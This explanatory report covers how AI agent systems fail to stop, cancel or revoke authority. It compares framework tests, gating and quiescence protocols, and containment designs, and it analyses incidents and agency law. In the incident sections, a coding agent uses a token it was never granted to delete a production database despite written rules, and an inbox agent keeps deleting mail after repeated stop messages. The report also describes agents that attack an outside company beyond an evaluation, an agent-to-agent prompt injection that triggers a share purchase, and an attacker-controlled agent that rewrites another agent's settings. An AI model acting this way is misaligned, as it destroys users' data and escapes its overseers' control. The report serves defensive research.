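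"Yes" in this table means that the failure occurred, and a dash means that the test did not apply or that Khan did not run it:

| Failure | LangGraph | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI | LangGraph.js |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel action took effect while approval was pending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Yes |
| Completed action ran again after a pause | Yes | No | No | No | — | Yes |
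| Blocking tool took effect after cancellation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | — |
| Non-blocking tool took effect after cancellation | No | — | No | No | — | Yes |
| Action took effect after a reported timeout | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A blocking tool occupies a thread of the program until it finishes. In all five Python frameworks, the blocking tool still took effect after the caller saw the run as cancelled. Non-blocking tools, which regularly hand control back to the program, stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. They did not stop in LangGraph.js, because JavaScript cannot interrupt that kind of pending work. Whether a cancellation works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote the tool, which the person who clicks "cancel" cannot see.

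LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline from outside. The only reason CrewAI's result isn't a "yes" is that it reported the timeout after the late work had finished and taken effect. OpenAI's framework wouldn't attach a timeout to a tool it couldn't interrupt, which at least warns the developer before anything runs.

Khan also tested Temporal, a system that runs long workflows and recovers them after a crash. A task that regularly reported its progress to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped in time. An otherwise identical task without these reports still took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour, but a developer has to know about it and write the code that reports progress.

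### Actions during an approval pause

Khan's main finding concerns approval rather than cancellation. Five of the frameworks, all except CrewAI, can pause before a sensitive action so that a person can decide, but the pause stopped only its own branch of the workflow. If one branch asks the manager to approve the report while a parallel branch sends it, the report goes out during the pause. She cannot prevent this by answering quickly, because the framework finishes the whole step before it can receive her answer.

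Whether an action takes effect while a workflow is paused for approval depends on the workflow's layout. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions after the approval on the same branch did, nor did any of the 331 scheduled for a later step on other branches. A developer can therefore avoid the failure by placing the sensitive action after the approval rather than in the same step.

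In agent systems, however, the model often decides which actions to request together. Khan gave four models three tasks that tended to produce the risky combination and connected them to LangGraph. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the sensitive action took effect while approval was still pending:

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
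| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 |

The experiment shows how often each model requested the risky combination. The action went ahead after every such request, which is unsurprising because the test workflow put the approval and the action on parallel branches. These figures do not measure how often work continues after a cancellation.

On tasks that Khan did not write, the models hardly ever combined an action needing approval with a harmless lookup. The τ-bench benchmark simulates customer service for shops and airlines. Over 431 turns with tool calls, two models produced 71 batches that contained an action needing approval, and none of them also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two actions needing approval together in 9 of its 52 batches, and Claude never did.

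The type of task seems to explain much of the difference. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Among customer-service tasks, 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks also require more than one consequential action. GPT-4o dates from 2024, though, so its rates are weak evidence of how newer models behave.

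Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports in which other users directly described a failed stop control. Five were about parallel approvals, six about repeated actions after a pause, and two about cancelled work that kept running. None of the five reports on parallel approvals described an action that took effect while somebody was deciding. The reports confirm that some of these failures occur outside the laboratory, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

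### A gate that every action must pass

Khan's proposed remedy is SoundGate, a small program outside the agent framework. Before a tool acts, it must send the gate three pieces of information: an identifier for the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate then works through the following checks:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, the gate refuses the action.
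2. If the gate has already released the same action once, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, the gate refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, the gate releases the action.

A tool that is still running after a cancellation may finish its calculations, but the gate blocks it from sending the email. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no sensitive action took effect during the pause. The gate added about one millisecond to each action that changed something.

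This protection holds only if every action goes through the gate, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. A tool that a developer forgot to connect to the gate still bypasses its check. Khan therefore also describes ways to make the operating system block all network connections except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Actions that don't use the network, such as writing to a shared folder, need further restrictions.

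The gate cannot recall an action it has already released, and if the gate is down, agents have to stop acting. It also cancels runs rather than permissions, so if the data agent fetched invoices for the report and the audit in the same run, cancelling that run at noon would stop both. Khan designed the tests and the gate, and nobody else appears to have evaluated the gate yet.

### Confirming that nothing can still act under a grant

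The manager's task also involves services that the company doesn't run, such as the charting agent's. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for confirming that work under one withdrawn grant has stopped at all of them, while work under other grants continues. They call this state root-scoped authorization quiescence. The root is the source of the authority, here the company's grant to the manager. The protocol has five steps:

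1. The company retires the grant. It makes a permanent record that the current version of the grant has ended. The same record fixes the list of services involved and the list of messages already sent under the grant.
2. The issuer blocks new authority. It refuses to create, extend or pass on any permission under the retired version. Agents that already hold a permission can still use it at this stage.
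3. Each service sets up a fence, a rule that refuses any further action under the retired version. The service enters the fence in the same log as the actions it accepts, so every action falls clearly before or after it.
4. The company accounts for messages in transit. Every message on the list must end in one of three ways: a listed service accepts it, a fence rejects it, or it expires.
5. A verifier examines the evidence and reports that the work has stopped, has not stopped, or is in an unknown state.

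Because of the third step, services don't need synchronised clocks. If the mail service accepts the report three seconds after noon and sets up its fence two seconds later, the report counts as accepted before the fence. The service has to issue a receipt for it, and the final result can still be "stopped". That result means that the services have accounted for everything they accepted before their fences, even if that was after noon, and will accept nothing more under the old grant.

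The fourth step is needed because checking the services one at a time can miss a message. Say the company finds the charting agent's inbox empty at 12:01 and the data agent's outbox empty at 12:02. A message that left the outbox at 12:01:30 and arrived a few seconds later would appear in neither check. Counting messages isn't enough either, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal. The protocol therefore gives each message a unique identifier and requires that

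messages sent = messages on the fixed list = messages with a final outcome

where each term is the exact set of identifiers.

In the last step, the result is "not stopped" if there is any evidence that something is still active, even if other evidence is missing. If there is no such evidence but a service hasn't responded or two records conflict, the result is "unknown". Without new evidence, "unknown" never changes to "stopped", however much time passes.

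### Seventeen cases and eleven assumptions

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol on 17 cases. The most informative ones involve an action that was already scheduled before anyone tried to stop it:

| What the experimenters did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received confirmation | 2 | Accepted |
| Also retired the grant, but set up no fence | 1 | Accepted |
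| Retired the grant and set up a fence | 2 | Refused |
| Did the same, then restarted the system or used a process with outdated records | 2 | Refused |

Since the action and its timing were the same in the first three rows, the fence must have stopped it. Other cases checked that the protocol reported "unknown" when a service revealed too little, and that work could continue under a different valid grant. All 17 cases had the outcome Zhu and Wang specified beforehand. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records they had deliberately falsified.

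The test ran entirely on local software, with simulated actions and no real MCP, A2A or OAuth service. It shows that the design works as intended in these cases, but not that existing services could support it.

A "stopped" result can be trusted only if nine assumptions hold. For example, all new authority must come through the issuer, the list of services must be complete, each piece of work must record which grant it relies on, every service must have a reliable fence, and a crash must not erase any records. Reaching a result at all requires two more assumptions, that the services eventually respond and that the remaining work eventually ends.

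In the invoice example, the charting agent's operator is the likely obstacle. A2A lets the operator hide the agent's tools and sub-agents, and the operator may not have a fence. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service can neither list its outstanding work nor block it, no method based on the remaining evidence can always give a correct "stopped" or "not stopped". The company would then have to accept "unknown" unless it had arranged for a fence before sending the charting agent any work. Even a "stopped" result would not remove the figures the charting agent had already received.

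### Restricting agents before anyone revokes their credentials

All of this takes time, and a company may suspect a problem before it decides whether to revoke anything. Two proposals would restrict agents in the meantime, while their credentials are still valid.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA* (a different Khan), separate what an agent may do at most from what it may do now. Let D be the set of actions that the chain of grants allows and E(t) the set that the agent can use at time t. Then

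E(t) = D ∩ C(t) ∩ K(t)

C(t) is the set of actions allowed in the current mode of that branch of the work, which can be normal, restricted or "jail". K(t) is the set of actions the company's policy allows, given the latest security reports about the agent and those above it in the chain. E(t) never contains anything outside D, so lifting a restriction later cannot give the agent more than it had at the start.

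If a monitor reports that the assistant is behaving strangely, the policy could let the data agent keep reading invoices for the report but stop it from changing anything. The data agent's work for the audit would be unaffected, because the assistant isn't part of that chain. Restrictions can also apply up the chain, so if the data agent reads a malicious invoice, the policy can limit what the assistant does with the results. If a security report that the policy requires is missing or out of date, the system denies the request.

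Agent-ZTA applies only when an agent makes a new request, so it doesn't cancel operations already in progress. It would not stop the report in the mail queue unless the mail service requested another decision before sending. It also relies on someone else to detect the problem and on every request passing through the policy check. Khan and Syed support the model with worked examples, which they say are not measurements.

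*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tracks data instead of grants by recording which agents read which outputs. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the system restricts only the agents that have used it, directly or through others. It can pause all of them ("full quarantine") or calculate the least disruptive set of restrictions that still keeps the bad data from reaching any protected action (the "optimised cut").

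Timing is part of this calculation. A restriction counts only if it can arrive before the action it is meant to stop:

current time + safety margin + delivery time < earliest time of the action

In the tests, the 99th-percentile time for a command to the busiest site was 2.3 seconds. In the workflow tests with late alerts, 76 harmful actions could still be prevented when the alert came. Agents had already issued only one of these, and the rest came later from agents that had read the faulty output, so cancelling queued actions alone would have achieved little.

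Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the built-in controls of A2A and LangGraph on the same tasks. A run counted as clean if no protected action based on the bad data took effect after the alert:

| Control | Clean runs | Unaffected work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
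| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: go back to an earlier state and run again | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling a single agent through A2A failed so often because other agents had already read that agent's output. When Zhan and colleagues compared matching runs of Airlock's two methods, full quarantine and an optimised cut, the difference was small and could be due to chance. It was clear in ten runs where the fault spread aggressively. The optimised cut kept all of the unaffected work in those runs, while full quarantine kept 54%.

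The agents in that comparison followed fixed scripts, but Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 tests in which language models prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar and controlled real lamps. In the runs with a false booking, the model that read the booking always treated it as real. Agents without Airlock then switched the wrong lamps and posted wrong announcements, while those with Airlock took no wrong protected action after the alert. When the false booking affected the overall plan, full quarantine left all six of a user's questions unanswered, while the optimised cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

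Airlock depends on its central record keeping up with the agents. In a stress test with 63 simulated sites, the record fell between 52 and 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean. In those runs, Airlock never reported that it had contained the fault, but it didn't prevent the harmful actions either. All the comparison runs began with a correct alert. Zhan and colleagues also exclude agents that try to evade the system.

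The two approaches would restrict different agents in the invoice example. If the assistant is compromised, Agent-ZTA can limit the data agent immediately, whereas Airlock would let it continue until it read something harmful. If an agent outside the manager's chain picks up a falsified figure from a shared folder, Airlock would find that agent through the record of who read the file. Agent-ZTA would miss it because no grant connects it to the assistant.

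## What have real incidents shown about excessive and unrevoked permissions?

Companies and users have published enough about five incidents from 2025 and 2026 to reconstruct who granted a permission, when somebody withdrew it and what happened in between. One of the five, the theft of tokens from the Drift chatbot, contains two different failures:

| Failure | Incident |
|---|---|
| Never revoked after the task ended | SpyCloud's token for Drift, 2025 |
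| Revoked too late | Other companies' tokens for Drift, 2025; the OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 |
| Revoked upstream only (shut off at the supplier, but still valid at the customer) | Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 |
| Wrong item revoked | Cline, February 2026 |
| Scope too broad from the start | PocketOS and Railway, April 2026 |

None of these incidents involved one agent passing authority to another. The Drift and Context.ai cases involved ordinary integrations, in which attackers used tokens stolen from AI products. Cline's token was also an ordinary credential, although an AI agent helped expose it. In the PocketOS and OpenClaw cases, a single agent took the harmful action. Delegation chains rely on the same kinds of credentials, so the same weaknesses would affect them.

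### Salesloft Drift: two late revocations and a forgotten token

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to find sales leads. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' accounts at other services, mainly Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own customers. Each customer had granted this access, and either the customer or Salesforce could have revoked it.

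*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's security researchers, gives the dates of the misuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company on the earlier intrusion.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder has access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, where it stores program code, and explores the Salesloft and Drift systems |
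| Date not published | The intruder takes customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems |
| 8 August | First known theft of data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | Attackers use tokens for a second product, Drift Email, to read email in a few Google accounts |
| 18 August | Last known theft from Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
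| 28 August | Google confirms the misuse of the email tokens and announces that it has revoked them |

The first revocation came two days after the last known theft. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

The email tokens remained valid for about nineteen days after their first known misuse, and for eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked. Salesloft had at first indicated that the theft did not affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the attackers also took tokens for Slack, Microsoft Azure, OpenAI and many other services. Drift held all of these tokens, but they came from separate grants, so revoking one left the others valid. Once an intruder had copied Drift's tokens, the safe response was to revoke everything Drift held, as with the compromised data agent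 in the invoice example.

In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce because of a "security issue". It did not mention the theft of tokens, so customers had little reason to search their records for signs of it.

Even revoking all of Drift's tokens would have left some of the damage in place. The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company. Customers had to find and replace these credentials themselves. A delegation graph would not have listed them, because nobody had granted them to Drift and they were in the text of records it could read.

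SpyCloud, a security company, was among the victims even though it describes itself as a former Drift customer. The breach exposed records about its customer relationships. According to SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident*, the company cut off the token as soon as it learned of the possible access. SpyCloud doesn't say when it stopped using Drift, so the token may have been idle for weeks or years.

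SpyCloud is the clearest case for earlier revocation. If it had revoked the token when it stopped using Drift, the stolen copy would have been useless without anyone having to detect the intruder. For current customers, earlier revocation depended on Salesloft noticing the theft, and it apparently didn't notice until the intruder was already taking data. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account.

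Narrower permissions could have limited the harm even if nobody had detected the attack. The attackers queried support cases, customer accounts, staff details and sales opportunities. They could not have made those queries with a token that could only add new leads, although some customers may have wanted the chatbot to look up existing accounts. Okta, which sells login software, had restricted where its token could be used from. *Salesloft-Drift Data Breach*, an article by the security vendor Xcitium, reports that the attempt on Okta failed because it came from an unrecognised internet address.

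Shorter token lifetimes alone would have helped less, because the attackers had refresh tokens as well.

### Context.ai: a closed product whose tokens still worked

In June 2025, Context.ai released an office product whose AI agents could build documents and act in a user's other applications. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions, although Vercel was not a Context.ai customer.

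According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company found an intruder in its cloud systems in March 2026, hired investigators, informed one customer and closed the systems that ran the product. The intruder had already copied some users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai learned this only in April, from information from Vercel and its own further investigation. Trend Micro, a security vendor, traces the intrusion to malware at Context.ai around February.

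Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. These systems held environment variables, settings where customers often keep passwords and API keys for their applications. The attacker could read the variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

Closing the product stopped Context.ai from using the tokens, but not anyone else who had a copy. Google would accept the tokens until somebody revoked them there. The employee or an administrator at Vercel could have done that, but neither knew of the theft in March. Neither company's statement gives the date the token stopped working.

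Revocation in March would have prevented the harm if the attacker hadn't yet used the token, but the published timelines don't show whether they had. The argument for a narrower grant is stronger. Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee approve such broad access. Requiring an administrator to approve outside applications could have stopped the grant in June 2025, or at least limited it to the documents the employee was working on.

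Both companies have a reason to emphasise the other's role. Vercel starts its account with the compromise at Context.ai and calls the attacker highly sophisticated, while Context.ai mentions Vercel's settings. But they agree on the facts that matter here, the stolen token and the route into Vercel.

Vercel's customers then faced the same problem with their own credentials. Vercel warned them that deleting a project, or even their whole account, would not make them safe. A database password copied from a project still works after the project is deleted, so customers had to change the password at the database first.

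### Cline: the wrong token deleted

Cline makes an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 it set up a separate AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, in a way that put its publishing credentials at risk. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives the company's account:

1. On 1 January 2026, a security researcher reported the weakness privately. Cline did not act on the report.
2. On 9 February, the researcher made it public. Within thirty minutes Cline removed the agent and began to replace its credentials.
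3. While doing so, somebody deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry from which developers install software. The exposed token stayed active.
4. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unauthorised party used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program.
5. By 11:23 a.m., Cline had published a clean version and revoked the right token.

On 9 February, Cline had checked the npm page that lists an organisation's tokens. It showed none active, but it didn't include the exposed token. Trying the old token to see whether npm refused it would have been more reliable. Cline now requires staff to check the credential itself instead of relying on a management page.

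Deleting the right token on 9 February would have prevented the unauthorised release, and acting on the January report would have closed the weakness 39 days earlier. A narrower grant is harder to define in this case because the sorting agent already had only limited permissions at GitHub. But its workflow shared resources with the workflow that published new versions, so an audit of the agent's own permissions could have missed the danger. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens, so it no longer stores a publishing token that someone could fail to revoke.

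The damage was small. The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, the personal agent discussed earlier, on users' machines without asking, and Cline found no malicious code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that users were exposed for about eight hours. A different intruder with the same token could have published a far more harmful version.

### PocketOS: a domain token that could delete a database

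PocketOS sells booking software to car rental companies and kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Somebody at PocketOS had created a Railway token for adding and removing web domains and left it in a file. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

When a credential didn't match, the agent looked for another token, found the one for domains and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, which relies on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The backups also appeared to be lost. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months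 old, so rental companies could not see recent bookings. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane and Railway agree that the token permitted far more than its purpose required, but they disagree about why. Crane wrote that Railway gave no warning that a token made for domains could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

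The narrower tokens he describes might not have been narrow enough. They can limit access to one workspace, project or environment. A token confined to staging would have protected the live database. But if PocketOS needed to manage its live service's domains, the token would have needed access to the live environment and might still have been able to delete the volume. A safe token for this job would also have been limited to domain operations. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications, offers permissions of that kind.

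Revoking the token would have helped only if PocketOS no longer needed it, and Crane's account leaves that unclear. Keeping the token where the agent could not access it would have worked in either case. Nobody had granted the token to the agent, but an agent that can read a developer's files can use any working credential it finds there.

The agent also had written rules against destructive actions. When Crane asked it to explain the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it only afterwards, in response to the question. The deletion is better evidence that written rules don't prevent an action that the agent's token permits.

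Railway responded by making such deletions reversible. Its website already allowed users to undo a deletion for 48 hours, but requests from programs took effect at once. Railway extended the 48-hour period to those requests, as described in its *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026). An agent with too broad a token can still delete a volume, but the owner has two days to notice and undo it. An undo period works better for deletions than for disclosures, since a company cannot take back data that an outsider has read.

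A misdirected coding agent at a small company exceeded its scope, and OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its own agents went beyond an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company.

### OpenClaw: stop messages without effect

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limit. According to Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent lost her instruction during compaction. Sun and colleagues found the same kind of loss when one model summarised work for another, but here a single agent lost the restriction from its own record.

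At 6:01 p.m. Yue told the agent not to go ahead. She told it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03, but it kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone. It stopped only when she went to the computer it was running on and ended its processes, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

Her messages withdrew her consent but did not change the agent's access to the mailbox, so they could work only if the agent read and obeyed them. Revoking that access at the mail service would not have required the agent's cooperation, although a cached token could have kept working briefly.

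A narrower grant would have been safer still. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made with permission to read her mail but not delete it. She could then have granted permission to delete after seeing the suggestions. The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but the promise didn't change its permissions.

The account is based on Yue's own posts and screenshots. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) therefore describes the events as reported, and describes the agent as having "attempted" to delete emails. It is unclear how many emails the agent deleted, but the screenshots show it issuing commands after she told it to stop.

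### Chains of agents, so far in demonstrations

Security researchers have shown that similar failures can occur between agents. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) collects several examples. Kolhe develops Okta's AI agent security business, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

In a demonstration by the security research team Unit 42, a financial assistant asked a malicious research agent for market news. The research agent hid an instruction in its answer. The assistant followed the instruction and bought ten shares, while the user saw only the news summary.

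In Kolhe's description of the steps, the assistant made the trade with its own permission, which suggests a confused deputy. Kolhe presents this as a failure to narrow permissions, with the research agent inheriting access to the assistant's trading tool. Giving the research agent a narrower token would not have prevented the trade, but limiting the assistant to reading news for that task would have, as would a confirmation screen that the agents could not operate.

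AppOmni, another security company, reported a related weakness in ServiceNow's Now Assist in October 2025. An agent with few privileges could recruit one with more and use it to extract data. The researcher Johann Rehberger gave an example in which a coding agent under an attacker's control changed the settings of a second coding agent that worked on the same files. It could do this because it had permission to write to a shared folder. Neither agent had delegated anything to the other, so a record of delegations would not have shown the link between them.

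These examples show that such attacks are possible in the systems tested. They don't include a victim, a loss or a date on which somebody should have revoked a permission, so they can't be placed on a timeline like the five incidents. Companies may have suffered such attacks without recognising them. Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by Krebs on Security, says attacks with valid tokens often go undetected because the attacker stays within the user's existing access.

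### How common are forgotten agent credentials?

Kolhe writes that 97% of non-human identities, meaning the accounts and credentials that software uses, have excessive privileges. He doesn't describe the sample or define "excessive", and the figure covers all kinds of software, not only AI agents. It also concerns how much credentials permit, so it doesn't show how many were left unrevoked after they were no longer needed. There appears to be no survey of unrevoked agent credentials with a published sampling method.

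The incidents can't fill that gap, because they became public when somebody misused a credential or an agent did visible damage. A forgotten token that nobody has misused leaves no incident to report. In the Drift case, the figure of more than 700 organisations counts those potentially affected by one theft, and most of them may have been using Drift normally. The number of former customers among them would be more useful, since their tokens should no longer have worked, but neither Google nor Salesloft has published it.

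## Does the law on agents and sub-agents apply to AI hierarchies?

Agency law has rules for legal agents who exceed their instructions or keep working after being dismissed. A legal agent, unlike an AI agent, is a person or organisation that acts for another, called the principal. The law also determines when the principal has to honour what a legal agent did, and who answers to whom when work passes down a chain of legal agents.

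### Actual and apparent authority

American judges developed most of these rules case by case. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) condenses them into numbered sections, which courts often follow although they are not legislation. Under section 1.01, agency arises when a principal shows that she wants somebody to act on her behalf and under her control, and that person agrees.

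The finance manager in the invoice example is herself a legal agent of her company. Suppose the company lets her buy credit reports on suppliers for up to 1,000 euros. She has actual authority for a purchase if, when she makes it, she reasonably believes, based on what the company has told her, that it wants her to make the purchase. She therefore has actual authority to place an order for 400 euros but not one for 1,500.

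The larger order may still bind the company through apparent authority, which depends on what the seller believes. Section 2.03 requires the belief to be reasonable and traceable to something the principal said or did. If the company introduced the manager to a credit bureau as its buyer and never mentioned a limit, the bureau can probably hold the company to the 1,500 euros. The manager's own claim that she may spend that much would not be enough.

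The bureau gets its money, and the company can then try to recover the loss from the manager, who broke the instruction. A legal agent must act loyally, stay within her actual authority and follow lawful instructions. She may not use the principal's confidential information for her own or an outsider's purposes.

The law also generally treats what a legal agent learns in connection with her duties as known to the principal (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). If the bureau tells the manager that it gives no refunds, the company can't later claim that it didn't know.

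### Appointing a subagent

A subagent is a person whom a legal agent appoints to do part of the work she agreed to do for the principal. Section 3.15 of the Restatement allows her to appoint a subagent only if she has actual or apparent authority to do so. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) writes that a legal agent typically has this authority when she reasonably believes, based on something the principal has communicated, that the principal consents, or when an emergency requires action and she can't reach the principal.

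The Indian Contract Act, 1872 starts from a similar position. Under section 190, a legal agent may not pass on work that she undertook to do personally, unless trade custom allows a subagent or the work requires one. The Act then distinguishes three situations:

| How the second person became involved | Whose acts they are towards outsiders | Who answers to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Properly appointed as a subagent (section 192) | The principal's | The appointing agent; the subagent only for fraud or wilful wrong |
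| Appointed without authority (section 193) | The appointing agent's | The appointing agent |
| Named to act for the principal, by someone entitled to do so (section 194) | The principal's | The person named |

The Act illustrates the last row with a landowner who tells his solicitor to sell an estate by auction and to employ an auctioneer. The auctioneer becomes the landowner's legal agent for the sale. Under section 195, the solicitor only has to choose the auctioneer with ordinary prudence, and if he does, he isn't responsible for the auctioneer's mistakes.

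The two systems differ on what a subagent owes the principal. In India, a properly appointed subagent normally answers only to the agent who appointed him. Under Section 3.15, he is an agent of both the principal and the appointing agent, so he also owes the principal duties such as loyalty. The appointing agent remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

### An order at five past noon

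Suppose the manager has appointed a freelance buyer, with the company's consent. At noon on Tuesday the company tells the manager that her authority has ended. At 12:05 the buyer orders a 400-euro report from the credit bureau.

Under section 210 of the Indian Act, when a legal agent's authority ends, so does the authority of every subagent that agent appointed. The section does not cover a subagent whom a second legal agent has also appointed, like the data agent in the invoice example. It is also subject to the Act's other rules on termination, including section 208. Under section 208, termination takes effect for a legal agent only when the agent knows of it, and for outsiders only when they know of it.

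The Act gives examples of both parts of this rule. In one, a principal revokes a legal agent's authority by letter, and the agent sells the goods for 100 rupees before the letter arrives. The sale binds the principal, and the agent keeps his five per cent commission. In another, the agent has received the letter but sells the principal's cotton to a buyer who hasn't heard of the revocation. The agent then runs off with the money. The buyer's payment is still valid against the principal, who bears the loss.

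The Restatement's sections on termination contain no cascade of this kind. Since section 3.15 makes the buyer a legal agent of the company, the ordinary rules apply to him directly. Under section 3.10, a revocation takes effect when the legal agent has notice of it. His authority can also end under section 3.09 if he should conclude from the circumstances that the company no longer wants him to act, for instance after hearing of the manager's dismissal. Even then, he keeps his apparent authority under section 3.11 for as long as the bureau can reasonably believe that he still acts for the company.

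Applied to the order at 12:05, the wording of the two texts suggests these results:

| Who knows of the withdrawal | Indian Contract Act | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the buyer nor the bureau | The order binds the company | It probably binds the company, through actual authority |
| Only the buyer | It binds the company | It binds the company if the buyer has apparent authority |
| Only the bureau | It probably doesn't bind the company | It arguably binds the company, because the buyer's actual authority hasn't ended |
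| Both | It doesn't bind the company | It doesn't bind the company |

The company usually has to pay in the most likely cases, where the bureau has heard nothing. To avoid paying, the company has to tell the bureau as well as the manager.

### Why software is not a legal agent

If the freelance buyer were replaced with a purchasing agent, a program that the manager's assistant started, neither set of subagent rules would cover the program, because both define a subagent as a person. The Restatement counts companies and public bodies as persons, but a person must be able to hold rights and owe obligations, and a program can do neither. A program also can't agree to act for someone in the way section 1.01 requires.

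The Restatement's official comments, which Kolt quotes, treat computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. According to Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, a machine or program can't be a legal agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Section 210 therefore doesn't end the purchasing agent's permissions, and section 208 doesn't entitle the agent to notice. The agent's access ends when a service stops accepting its credentials.

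This position could change. Kolt points out that the comment describes the law "at present" and cites only one article in support. Some of the scholars he lists argue that a principal who uses a computer as she would use a human agent should face the same legal rules, while others think this would complicate the law for no benefit. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a program becomes more autonomous.

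Agency law already applies to the people and companies around the software, including the manager. The firm that runs the charting agent is an organisation, so it can be a legal agent or subagent too, although it may simply be selling a service. Kolt quotes a comment in the Restatement that these roles are often hard to tell apart, and that one party can move between them during a single transaction.

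### Agency law as a guide to design

Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" for AI agents, but does not claim that it governs them. He uses it because it deals with how to benefit from someone else's discretion without being at their mercy, a problem that AI agents also pose.

Kolt's main example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction doesn't specify which site to use, which customers to approach or what kinds of deal to make. A human legal agent would have to infer what the principal reasonably wants and sometimes ask. Kolt suggests developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their user's goals, so that they ask more often. He also discusses a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to explain how its actions serve the user.

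A legal agent generally needs consent before appointing a subagent. Many agent frameworks fall short of this standard because they let an orchestrator create sub-agents at its own discretion. Claude Code comes closer to the legal rule by checking whether the user requested a delegated task. The exception for emergencies would have to be read narrowly for AI agents, since they can usually pause and message the user.

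Other questions have no ready answer in the case law. Kolt asks whether an AI agent may hire human workers for tasks it cannot do, and whether a sub-agent should report only to the orchestrator that created it or also to the user. If the user's goals differ from the orchestrator's, the sub-agent may have much less information about the user's. He concludes that agency law offers some guidance on these questions but is unlikely to resolve them completely.

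Kolt also examines three ways in which principals control human agents, and finds that each works poorly on software:

- Incentives assume that the agent wants something, such as money. They also address disloyalty, whereas AI agents often fail because they aren't competent at the task.
- Monitoring is difficult when agents act faster than people can follow. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways.
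- Enforcement relies on dismissal, fines and loss of reputation, none of which necessarily deters a program.

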